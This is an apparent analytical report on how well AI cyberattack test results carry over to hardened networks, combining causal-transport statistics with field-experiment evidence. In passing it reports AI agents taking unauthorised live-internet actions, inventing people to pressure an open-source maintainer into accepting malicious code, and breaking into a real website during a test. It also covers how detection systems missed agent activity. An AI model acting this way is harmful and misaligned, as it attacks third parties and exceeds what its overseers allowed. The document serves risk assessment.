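The gap can be much larger. Suppose that in a trial on easy networks, a security team cuts the model's success rate from 80% to 40%, and that without a team the model succeeds on 20% of hardened networks. If the team halves the success rate on hardened networks too, it falls to 10%. If the team instead divides the odds of success by six, as it did in the trial (from 4 to ⅔), the rate falls to 4%. The item-response formula implies 4% if the team adds a fixed amount to a network's difficulty, since that always divides the odds by the same number.

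The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues, in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016), proposed choosing the measure by asking how a treatment changes individual outcomes. In terms of attacks, let g be the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed when the defence is present, and h the share of otherwise failing attacks that still fail. If the success rate without the defence is p, the rate with it is

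gp + (1 − h)(1 − p)

If the defence never helps an attacker, h is 1 and the rate is gp, so the ratio of success probabilities is the same on any network with the same g, whatever its starting rate. If the defence never stops an attack and only creates new ways in, g is 1 and the ratio of failure probabilities stays the same instead. In both cases, the odds ratio changes with the starting rate.

A trial on one set of networks can't determine both g and h. In the example, the security team may have stopped half of the otherwise successful attacks and let in none that would otherwise have failed. The result would be the same if the team had stopped 56% of the otherwise successful attacks and accidentally let in a quarter of the others. On the hardened networks, attacks would succeed 10% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second, which is higher than the 20% without a team.

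Huitfeldt and colleagues argued that selection diagrams may not help with this kind of problem. If easy and hardened networks have different starting rates for unmeasured reasons, the diagram has a selection node on the outcome, and under the standard analysis the result can't carry over. Yet it can carry over if g and h are the same in both kinds of network.

Carlos Cinelli and Pearl replied that this conclusion depends on an assumption about how the outcome comes about, which an ordinary diagram does not specify. For example, an analyst might assume that an attack succeeds if a route exists and the security team misses the intruder. Cinelli and Pearl argue that once the analyst adds that rule to the model, the diagram leads to the same results as Huitfeldt's method and shows when those results fail.

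The two sides largely agree about the mathematics, and Cinelli and Pearl make the stronger argument about diagrams. No effect measure is inherently stable. If companies with tighter settings also hire better security teams, g is lower on hardened networks, and a trial on easy ones will make those teams look less effective than they are. If intruders move more quietly on tight networks, g is higher there, and the trial will make the teams look more effective than they are. An analyst who draws a diagram with separate nodes for the route and the team at least has to say which of these differences is absent.

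## What do tests and attacks on live systems add?

Tests on live systems show that AI models can break into current products and working networks where nobody planted a weakness. They show much less about defenders, because no security team in these tests was trying to stop the models. Records of real attacks are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, but they help show how many organisations still have the weaknesses that models exploit on easy ranges.

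### Real targets with no planted route

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of the same name, with 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including phones, routers, databases and image-processing software. To make each test repeatable, Irregular fixes the product and its settings, the model's starting position and the goal, such as reading the messages on a phone. The model chooses its own route, and it succeeds only if it recovers a hidden flag that it could not reach without breaking the product's security. Irregular keeps the targets' normal defences where the test setup allows.

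Irregular also records partial progress. In one kind of phone challenge, it installs an app with a distinctive name that the phone's browser can't legitimately access. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never finishes the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol has found exploitable flaws in up-to-date products. Irregular reports that Sol found a flaw in a widely used database server that let someone with a read-only account run commands on the underlying machine. Irregular estimates that this would take an experienced practitioner several days. Sol also found that a malicious app could read, change or delete other apps' files on several current phones with the latest security updates.

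But Sol failed most of the challenges, and even GPT-6 Astra's better results don't give a success rate for products in general. Irregular picks challenges to cover a wide range of predicted difficulty, so the overall rate depends on the mix. Astra did well on Easy challenges and never solved an Elite one, so including more of either would have changed the average a lot.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI tested models against a whole cloud platform instead of single products. The target was a separate staging copy of AISI's research platform, with no real users or data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal their credentials. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. The route depended on a misconfiguration that AISI's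 engineers hadn't known about and thought a routine review would probably have missed. AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the exercise doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

The largest live target was a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. On this network, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared AI agents with ten professionals who break into systems with the owners' permission. Everyone received a student-level account. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other AI agents and a separate module that checks what they find. The better of its two versions submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall. That ranking is based on a single run, and it isn't a success rate because the scoring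 rewarded severe and technically difficult findings.

An organisation can have strict security rules and still own many easy targets. The university required monthly vulnerability scans, prompt patching and a firewall on each machine, with stricter controls for riskier systems. Each of the ten professionals still found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them system or administrator access.

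### Alerts without a response

These tests included some real defences, but left out the people who would normally act on an alert.

| Test | Defences present | Response to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | The products' own protections | None |
| AISI's staging platform | The same detection systems as the live platform | None reported; AISI's own security staff helped to run the exercise |
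| University network | The university's normal controls | IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked |

The AISI exercise provides the best evidence on detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing that the autonomous agents did. A more advanced system flagged some of their behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

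A team that relies on alerts can't stop more attacks than the system flags. If the system flags 60% of attacks and the team acts in time on half of those, the team stops 30% of all attacks. AISI's exercise doesn't provide the share of attacks flagged or the share of alerts acted on in time, but testers could measure the first without letting anyone interfere with the attack.

On the university network, the IT staff's restraint helped both the professionals and the AI agents, so their ranking is more informative than the raw number of findings. But the ranking could also change under real conditions if AI agents set off more alerts than people do.

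### Practice scores and live results

Lin and colleagues also directly checked whether practice scores carry over, which is rare. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with two scaffolds on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and then on the university network.

| Scaffold, with GPT-5 | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the university network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |

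The researchers attributed the small gap on Cybench to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS beat half of the professionals, while CyAgent had the lowest score among participants that found a vulnerability. CyAgent finished in under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten hours that the researchers scored. Keeping track of a long search doesn't help a scaffold on short tasks, so the Cybench results didn't predict this difference.

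To see why ARTEMIS missed some vulnerabilities that people had found, the researchers gave it hints of varying detail about four of them. With hints, it found each one at least once. They concluded that it struggled mainly to recognise where to look, not to carry out the attack. A range with one planted route and few distractions gives a model less practice at recognising where to look.

Live networks also contain oddities that test designers wouldn't think to build. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a remote-access web page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the page's graphical interface and missed the flaw. The professionals gave up on an old server whose encryption modern browsers rejected, but both versions of ARTEMIS got around the browser problem by working from the command line, and broke in.

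### Counting flaws instead of flags

A flag records whether the model reached one goal, but a real system may have many flaws. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a protocol that scores every valid vulnerability a model reports:

1. Experts list the target's known flaws.
2. A language model compares each reported finding with the list.
3. A matching algorithm makes sure that each flaw earns credit only once.
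4. Experts periodically review findings that match nothing, and add any real flaws to the list.

Testers repeat the whole process and report both the average result per run and the combined findings of all runs. In a trial of the protocol, no setup found every flaw in a single run. Combining three runs of Strix, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly doubled the share of flaws found. PentAGI, another agent using the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its combined findings were much less reliable.

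The trial used three deliberately vulnerable applications, with 108 known flaws between them, and no live systems, despite the paper's title. One application came from a capture-the-flag benchmark that normally scores a single flag, yet the experts listed 20 vulnerabilities in it. So a success may have come through a different route even on a range with a planted one.

The protocol would be harder to use on a hardened target. If experts know of no flaws in a system and a model reports none, the model may have searched badly, or there may have been no flaws it could find. The researchers also left for future work the case where owners patch the target between runs.

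False reports matter to attackers as well as testers, because both have to sort through them. AISI found that models produced the most reports of serious flaws when they only read its source code, but many of those flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Attacks on the running system gave fewer but more reliable results.

### What real incidents look like

The best-documented early case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the confirmed success rate was 10% to 20%.

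This success rate is for a model working with people. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, using mostly standard open-source tools, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work. There may have been more intrusions than Anthropic could confirm, and Anthropic may have cut some attacks short by banning the group's accounts as it found them.

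Other incidents began as tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI (2026) describes one case in which Irregular gave a fictional target a name that was also a real web address and mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The model broke into the real website through what appeared to be a basic flaw, then used credentials it found to operate the site.

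Nobody had picked that website for being weak, so in one respect it represents ordinary websites better than a victim chosen by a criminal. But it is only one site, and a failed attempt might never have become known.

In another incident, people did stop the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated attack in which the models had internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

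The attempts that AISI considered most serious all failed. This is weak evidence that alert people can stop an AI attacker, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and AISI wrote that several attempts came close to succeeding.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and gave as examples a forgotten access key and an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. In *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), its technology chief quotes the agency's account, in which the AI agents probed internet-facing services in quick succession, knocked some offline and gained footholds through others.

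GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit agency, describes an American case that fits the same pattern. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords, and got into devices that had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity.

### Who gets into the records

Incident records over-represent successes because victims often don't notice failed attacks and have little reason to report those they do. The records also over-represent easy targets because attackers look for weak organisations and succeed more often against them.

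Suppose criminals attack 1,000 organisations, of which 200 have left an access key exposed online. The attack works on 50% of the organisations with an exposed key and 2% of the others. That produces 100 victims with an exposed key and 16 without. If only the victims appear in the records, the attack seems to work every time, although its true success rate is 11.6%. The records would also show that 86% of victims had an exposed key, compared with 20% of the organisations attacked.

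An analyst can undo the second distortion with one more number. The odds that a victim has the weakness equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by the ratio of the two success rates:

victim odds = population odds × (success rate with the weakness ÷ success rate without it)

Here the victim odds are 100 to 16, or 6.25, and the ratio is 50% divided by 2%, or 25. Dividing 6.25 by 25 gives population odds of 0.25, which correspond to the correct share of 20%. Tests on ranges with and without the weakness could supply the ratio.

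This calculation works only if the criminals were equally likely to attack every organisation. If they were twice as likely to attack one with an exposed key, the victim odds would double, and the same calculation would put the share at 33%. Analysts therefore need to know how attackers chose their targets, but attackers rarely reveal this.

Seeing only detected attacks adds a bias in the other direction. The NCSC described the new AI attacks as noisy and easy to detect, but it can only describe attacks that somebody detected, so quieter and more skilful ones may be missing. The agency warned that future tools might prioritise stealth more, and some attackers are already working on it. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used AI agents to test malicious code against different security products.

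Searching a network whether or not anyone has attacked it avoids some of these problems. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government's Project DROMOS used AI to search the government's own live networks and found hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities. Some may be false alarms, and the total doesn't give a rate without the number of systems searched. Still, these findings and the university's results make it hard to assume that organisations with security staff and written rules have few easy ways in.

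Evidence from tests and attacks on live systems improves the weights in a transport formula. In the earlier invented example, a model beat 80% of loosely configured networks and 20% of tightly configured ones, and a tenth of the supposedly hardened target population was loose. If live searches showed that half of that population was loose, the model's estimated success rate without responders would rise from 26% to 50%, with no change in its skill.

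### Softer suppliers

An organisation's security depends on the other companies' software it trusts as well as on its own settings. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that they got in through third-party software. The agents found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. As a security company, Cathedral benefits from a dramatic result, but Anthropic confirmed that the agents had gained limited access.

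Anthropic also said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had cut off the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary. Anthropic added that nobody had accessed its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. We can learn little from this about how well Anthropic guards its weights unless the agents tried to steal them.

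On the diagram of an attack, suppliers' security is another cause of a foothold, and it needs its own selection node if the test range has no suppliers. Suppose a company relies on 20 suppliers, and an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in through each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets in through at least one supplier with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all 20 depend on the same login service, so that the attacker can get in through either all of them or none, the probability is 5%. In both cases, improving the company's own settings may not change the probability much.

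How much a supplier matters also depends on the attacker's goal. Sales software, for example, may hold customer records but have no connection to the machines that store model weights. A supplier can therefore make a company easy to enter without making its best-protected assets easy to reach. Anyone making a claim about "hardened targets" should specify whether they mean the company in general or those assets.

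Open-source projects are suppliers too. The agent that proposed malicious code during AISI's tests was trying to exploit users' trust in such a project, which might have led them to run the code without checking it.

### Patching and the date of a result

People who test live systems usually get the weaknesses fixed. AISI corrected its misconfiguration, and Lin and colleagues report that the university repaired every vulnerability before they published. Irregular tells affected companies what its tests find. A published success on a live system may therefore depend on weaknesses that have since been fixed.

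Irregular deals with this by taking "snapshots", which are dated records of the challenges, product versions, settings and goals in use. It warns against comparing one model's results from June with another's from September, even on the same snapshot. The task may become easier in between if somebody publishes details of a flaw, or harder if Irregular updates the product to a version without the flaw.

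Outside the laboratory, a fix takes effect only when customers install it. Suppose a model breaks into 90% of companies that run the old version of a program and 5% of those that run the new one. When half of the companies have updated, its success rate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%

The rate keeps falling as more companies update, but a large group may never update. The NCSC says that even government-linked hackers often exploit flaws that already have a patch. Results on old software versions therefore stay relevant to companies with poorly maintained systems long after they stop applying to companies with well-maintained ones.

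The number of patches grew quickly in 2026. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing them at record rates. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but these totals also include flaws that people found without AI.

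At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. The NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks is consistent with this, because those attacks used familiar weaknesses. So far, attackers seem to have gained more from finding familiar weaknesses quickly than from discovering new flaws.

Later models have still found new flaws. Sol found several that were previously unknown, although GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe ones. GPT-6 Astra then solved 86 challenges in a comparison where Sol solved 34, so Astra solved at least 52 that Sol did not. Those 52 challenges don't correspond to 52 new flaws, since exploiting one flaw may solve several challenges, and Sol may have noticed some flaws without managing to exploit them. But if patching had been removing flaws faster than models improved, the number of successes should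 have fallen.

A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations could help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one search finds 40 flaws, a second finds 50, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 20, or 100. The two searches have found 70, which leaves about 30. If only 5 appear in both, the estimated total rises to 400. On the university network, most of the vulnerabilities that the professionals reported appeared in only one or two people's findings, which suggests that they missed many others.

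The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two similar AI models may look in the same places and miss the same flaws, so the overlap in their findings would make the estimated number of flaws too low. GPT-5.5 and Sol may have found the same severe flaws because few others existed or because they searched in similar ways. A stronger model may also find flaws that neither of them could, so an estimate based on today's models can't show when patching will leave the next model with nothing to find.

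## How often do field experiments give the same answer at a new site?

Field experiments seldom give exactly the same answer at a new site. The direction of an effect often carries over better than its size, and even ten early trials can overstate an effect. Economists know this because they have tried some programmes in many places and can compare predictions from the first trials with later results. AI testers have little data of this kind, since few have run the same model on more than a handful of networks.

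A "site" here includes the place, its local economy, the people who receive the programme and the organisation that runs it. A new site can differ in any of these. Site selection bias is the error that arises because trial sites differ from the places where people will use the result. Repeating the trial doesn't remove this bias if the same kinds of place keep volunteering.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gives an example from medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

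### Home energy reports

Allcott's main evidence comes from Opower, a company that mails letters to households on behalf of electricity utilities. Each letter compares a household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gives tips on saving energy. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had used the letters in 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households. The letters varied little, so the trials were close to 111 repeats of the same experiment.

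The first ten trials overstated the effect at later sites by about a third. They seemed like a good basis for a forecast because they covered about 508,000 households in different parts of the country. The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.67% in those trials and 1.26% at the next 101 sites.

Chance doesn't explain the decline. The letters saved at least 1.34% at each of the first 11 sites, but less than that at 67 of the next 100. If sites had joined in random order, each later site would have had a 1 in 12 chance of doing worse than all of the first 11, so we would expect about 8 such sites in 100.

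An even earlier academic experiment was more misleading. Researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites.

### Why the early sites did better

Some of the selection was deliberate. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had more electricity to save, and added other customers later. Within a utility, each new group saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

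Other differences arose without anybody looking for the most responsive customers. Opower's founders had approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, and neither side knew much about where the letters would work best. Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers, who also responded more to the letters, tended to join earlier. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, or until regulators demanded more energy saving. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they paid less attention to what their utility sent them.

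Selection can also make early results too low. Larger utilities were more likely to join, and the letters may work slightly less well in cities, where people are less likely to know the neighbours they are compared with. For Opower, the selection effects that made early results too high were stronger.

Adding more sites improved the estimate surprisingly slowly. The first ten of the 111 sites missed the overall average by about 0.36 percentage points, whereas ten sites drawn at random would typically have missed it by about 0.14. Allcott found that estimates from sites added in the order they joined became about as accurate as estimates from random sites only when 10 to 30 sites were left to add.

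### Why household data did not correct the error

Allcott had detailed data on the households in the first ten trials, including their electricity use, heating, house size and local income. He used them to adjust the early results to the populations at the later sites, much as the age formula adjusts a Los Angeles trial to New York's population.

| Estimate for the later 101 sites | Average saving |
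|---|---|
| First ten sites, unadjusted | 1.67% |
| First ten sites, reweighted to match the later households | 1.66% |
| First ten sites, adjusted with a linear formula | 1.92% |
| Actual result | 1.26% |

Reweighting made almost no difference, and the linear formula made the forecast worse, mainly because of electric heating. In the early trials, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes. These homes were more common at the later sites, so the formula predicted larger savings there. But the later sites also differed in ways that reduced savings, and the household data didn't capture enough of those differences.

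Some of those differences, such as who owns the utility, are the same for all of a utility's customers. Data on individual customers can't show their effect unless the sample includes enough utilities of each type. When Allcott added data on the utilities, he could explain just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites. The rest came from something he hadn't measured, which a selection diagram would show as a selection node pointing at the outcome, with no measured variable to block the path.

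The errors in the two adjusted forecasts, 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, would overstate the first year's savings from a nationwide programme by $560 million to $920 million.

Even so, the early trials were a better guide than weaker evidence from the site itself. Allcott also estimated the effect at the first ten sites without the control groups, by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters arrived. This gave a saving of 2.9% instead of the true 1.67%, a larger error than in either forecast. Similarly, a careful test on a different network may be more informative than incident reports from the network we care about, if nobody knows how many attacks failed.

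### When a different organisation runs the programme

Opower's letters were much the same everywhere, but most programmes depend on the people who deliver them. In Kenya, researchers tested a programme that hired extra teachers on short-term contracts to reduce class sizes and give teachers a stronger incentive to perform. The study took place in 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

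The programme raised test scores when a non-governmental organisation ran it and had no effect when the government did. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, in *Scaling Up What Works*, traced the difference to practical problems in running the programme and to political forces that its expansion set off. The organisation's version worked in varied parts of the country, so someone who had seen only those results might have expected the programme to work anywhere, even with the government as the employer.

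The difference came from how people carried out the programme, as it did with the pilot programmes that had unusually good staff. Adjusting for the pupils' backgrounds wouldn't have helped, because the difference didn't come from the pupils.

In an AI test, the scaffold and the person directing the model play the role that the organisation plays in a field experiment. A skilled testing team's result may therefore not hold for a novice using the same model against the same target, just as GPT-5's ranking on the university network changed with its scaffold.

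The result in Kenya may not be unusual. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after controlling for study size.

### Academic nudges and government nudges

A nudge is a small change, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives or offering much money. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 26 trials from academic journals with 126 run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. They measured how much each nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged, such as getting a vaccine or paying a bill.

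| Trials | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Academic, as published | 8.7 percentage points |
| Academic, corrected for selective publication | 3.9 percentage points |
| Government units | 1.4 percentage points |

The measured effect of nudges was five-sixths smaller in the government units' trials than in published academic trials, but about two-thirds of that gap comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish trials that found something. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial with no statistically significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. The government units kept a record of every trial, whatever it found.

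Small trials made the bias worse. The median academic nudge was tested on 484 people, which was enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points 80% of the time. In a trial that size, a measured effect is statistically significant only if it is above about 4.4 points. If the true effect were 2 points, every trial that found a significant benefit would report more than twice the true effect. The median government nudge was tested on about 10,000 people, which lowers the cut-off to below 0.6 points.

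DellaVigna and Linos simulated what would happen if the government's nudge trials were as small as the academic ones and equally subject to selective publication. The same nudges would have appeared to have an average effect of about 3.4 points instead of 1.4.

The remaining 2.5 points could reflect real differences between the two settings. For example, academics delivered 28% of their nudges in person, compared with less than 1% for the government units, and in-person nudges had larger effects. An agency that has to reach millions of people can rarely visit them, so this difference is partly due to scale. But the corrected academic average is imprecise, so chance could also explain the gap.

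The government units weren't repeating the academic experiments, so the comparison can't show how well any particular nudge carries over, but it shows why we need every result, or at least a count of the missing ones, before comparing two sets of tests. An example would be comparing a security company's publicised break-ins with a government laboratory's full record of attempts.

### How much do sites really differ?

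Trials at two sites can give different results even if the true effect is the same at both, because each trial measures the effect with some error. Between-site variance measures only how much the true effects differ.

Suppose a tutoring programme raises exam pass rates by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points at five sites, and each result has a standard error of 2 points. The results have a mean of 6 and a variance of 10. Measurement error alone would produce a variance of 2², or 4. That leaves an estimated variance of 6 between the sites' true effects, which is a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

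The average of the five results has a standard error of √(10/5), or about 1.4 points. Its 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 3.2 to 8.8. A prediction for a sixth site must also allow for the difference between that site and the average:

√(6 + 2) ≈ 2.8

The interval for the sixth site's true effect is twice as wide, at about 0.5 to 11.5. Testing 500 sites with the same spread of results would narrow the interval around the average to 5.7 to 6.3, but the prediction for one more site would still run from 1.2 to 10.8. More trials give a better estimate of the average without making the sites any more alike. (With only five sites, both intervals should really be wider, because the between-site variance is itself a rough estimate.)

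At Opower's 111 sites, the measured savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and an average standard error of only 0.18. Measurement error therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the variance, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.41 points. The average saving was 1.31%, known to within about 0.1 points, but the saving at another site from the same population would probably be between about 0.5% and 2.1%. The letters would almost certainly save electricity at a new site, though a prediction of how much could easily be wrong.

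### Microcredit

Results agreed better in trials of microcredit, which provides small loans to poor households. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) combined seven randomised trials from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The lenders' interest rates ranged from 12% to 100% a year, yet about 60% of the variation in measured effects was sampling error. That figure is an average over several outcomes and several ways of measuring sampling error's share of the variation.

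Meager used a hierarchical model, which estimates the average effect and the differences between sites together. In its simplest form it has two parts:

measured effect at site k ~ N(τₖ, seₖ²)

τₖ ~ N(τ, σ²)

N stands for a normal distribution, with its mean and variance in brackets. The first line means that the measured effect at a site varies around the true effect there, τₖ, because of sampling error. The second means that the true effects vary around an overall average, τ, with between-site variance σ². The model moves each site's estimate towards the average, and the share of the distance it moves is

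seₖ² / (σ² + seₖ²)

In the tutoring example, this share is 4/(6 + 4), or 40%. The estimate for the site that measured 10 points would be revised to 8.4, because its high result was probably partly luck.

Meager found that access to microcredit raised business profits by about $7 per two weeks, compared with an average of about $95 in the control groups (both adjusted for local prices). For a new site, she estimated a 50% chance of an effect between $0 and $11, a 25% chance of a larger effect and a 25% chance of a negative one. The 95% prediction interval was almost three times as wide as the confidence interval from an ordinary pooled analysis. So even when results agree fairly well, we may not be able to predict whether a programme will help at the next site.

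The agreement also hid a difference between households. Microcredit had almost no effect on profits at any site for households that hadn't previously run a business. For households that had, the average effect was larger but varied much more from site to site. The researchers in India had found a large benefit for these households, but at some other sites the effect was negligible or negative.

AI tests could produce the same kind of misleading agreement. If a model fails on ten well-defended networks, the results agree perfectly, but they don't help predict which network the next model will beat first.

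Meager's predictions apply only to sites that are "exchangeable" with those already studied, meaning that an analyst has no reason beforehand to expect a larger or smaller effect there. Opower's later sites were not exchangeable with its first ten, although an analyst in 2010 might not have known it. We know in advance that hardened networks are not exchangeable with easy ones, because somebody has deliberately made them harder to attack. A prediction interval based on easy networks therefore overstates the attacker's chances on hardened ones, no matter how many easy networks were studied.

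### Trials planned together

Some researchers plan trials in several countries from the start. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and their colleagues tested an anti-poverty programme in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. The programme gave very poor households a productive asset, usually livestock, along with training, regular visits and temporary financial support. Across the six countries, households were still consuming more a year after the programme ended. Honduras did worse than the others, partly because many of the chickens given to households there died.

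The pooled analysis estimated one common effect for all six countries. As Meager points out, this method doesn't estimate how much effects vary between sites or allow for that variation in its margin of error. The pooled result is good evidence that the programme can work in very different places, but its margin of error is too narrow for predicting the effect in a seventh country, where something like the Honduran chicken disease could occur.

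The Metaketa Initiative, run by a network of political scientists called EGAP, coordinates its trials more closely. Research teams agree in advance on a common question and measures, and commit to publishing their results together. In the first round, six trials in five countries gave voters information about their politicians' performance. On average, this had no detectable effect on how people voted. A later round tested community policing in six countries and found no general improvement in crime or in trust in the police.

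These null results are more informative than those from a similar number of separate studies would be, because disappointing trials could not go unreported. AI developers and government testers could make the same commitment before they test a model on several ranges.

### The wider record

Vivalt's review covers far more programmes, drawing on 635 papers and 15,024 estimated effects from 20 types of programme in international development, according to Collins in *Generalisability*. Vivalt found that effects varied a great deal between studies of the same type of programme, though much less after she accounted for the studies' characteristics.

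The forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* reproduces Vivalt's estimate, from an early draft of the review, that after one study finds a significant benefit, there is a 61% chance that the next finds no significant effect. This figure may overstate the disagreement between studies, because a study can miss a real effect. If a programme had exactly the same benefit everywhere, and each study had a 40% chance of detecting it, the next study would still find no significant effect 60% of the time. To learn whether sites differ, we have to compare the sizes of the effects and their margins of error.

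### Households and defenders

Many of the causes of site selection bias in field experiments also apply to AI tests. Testers use networks they build themselves, which tend to be easy targets, or networks whose owners agree to be attacked. Owners who agree may be more careful about security than those who refuse, which would make attackers look less capable than they are.

Households, however, don't try to defeat an energy report. They may throw it away, but only about 0.6% of those in Opower's treatment groups asked the utility to stop sending it in the first year. A security team that notices an attack will change the network to stop it, and may work harder the further the attack gets. That response could make results differ far more between sites than Opower's did. Opower's reports saved some electricity at every site, whereas the AI attackers in the June 2026 study won every trial on one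 network and none on another.

Kenya's teacher programme is a closer parallel, because expanding it set off political reactions that helped to undo it. A small trial would not have revealed those reactions.

Attackers can also look for the easiest victim, whereas a government planning a national programme cares mainly about the average effect across sites. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time against each of nine companies and 60% of the time against a tenth company. The average is 10.5%, but an attacker who can identify the weak company has a 60% chance. When success rates vary more between targets, attackers gain more from choosing among them, and the average becomes a worse guide for defenders.

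Attacks on software may carry over better than social programmes in one respect, because copies of a program with the same version and settings normally have the same flaws, whereas people can react differently to the same letter. An attack that works reliably on one copy will probably work on another, so the between-site variance for that step may be close to zero. Results from easy ranges should carry over best for steps that depend only on the software, and worst for steps that a defender can interrupt.

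## Can adjusting for measured differences predict the result at a new site?

Adjusting for measured differences sometimes predicts the result at a new site, but not reliably. It has worked best when researchers had results from many sites and had measured features of both the sites and the people in them. Even then, those features left much of the difference between sites unexplained, and forecasts that didn't include this unexplained variation were overconfident.

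To check an adjustment, researchers need experiments at two sites. They start with the full results from the first site but only the recorded features of the people at the second. They adjust the first result to fit those features, then compare this prediction with the result of the second experiment. Allcott checked his forecasts for Opower's later sites this way.

### Three ways to adjust

The transport formula needs a success rate for every combination of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations, most of which will have no data, so analysts use models to estimate the missing rates.

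Weighting makes the tested group resemble the target population. *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* gives the steps:

1. Put the study's participants and a sample of the target population in one dataset, and mark which are which.
2. Estimate from the recorded features each participant's odds of belonging to the study.
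3. Weight each participant by one divided by those odds.

In the earlier invented example, testers attacked 80 loosely configured networks and 20 tight ones, and the model beat 80% of the loose ones and 20% of the tight ones. Suppose a sample of 100 networks from the target population has 10 loose and 90 tight. A loose network's odds of being in the study are 80 to 10, so its weight is 1/8. A tight network's odds are 20 to 90, so its weight is 4.5. The weighted success rate is

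(80 × 0.125 × 80% + 20 × 4.5 × 20%) / 100 = 26%

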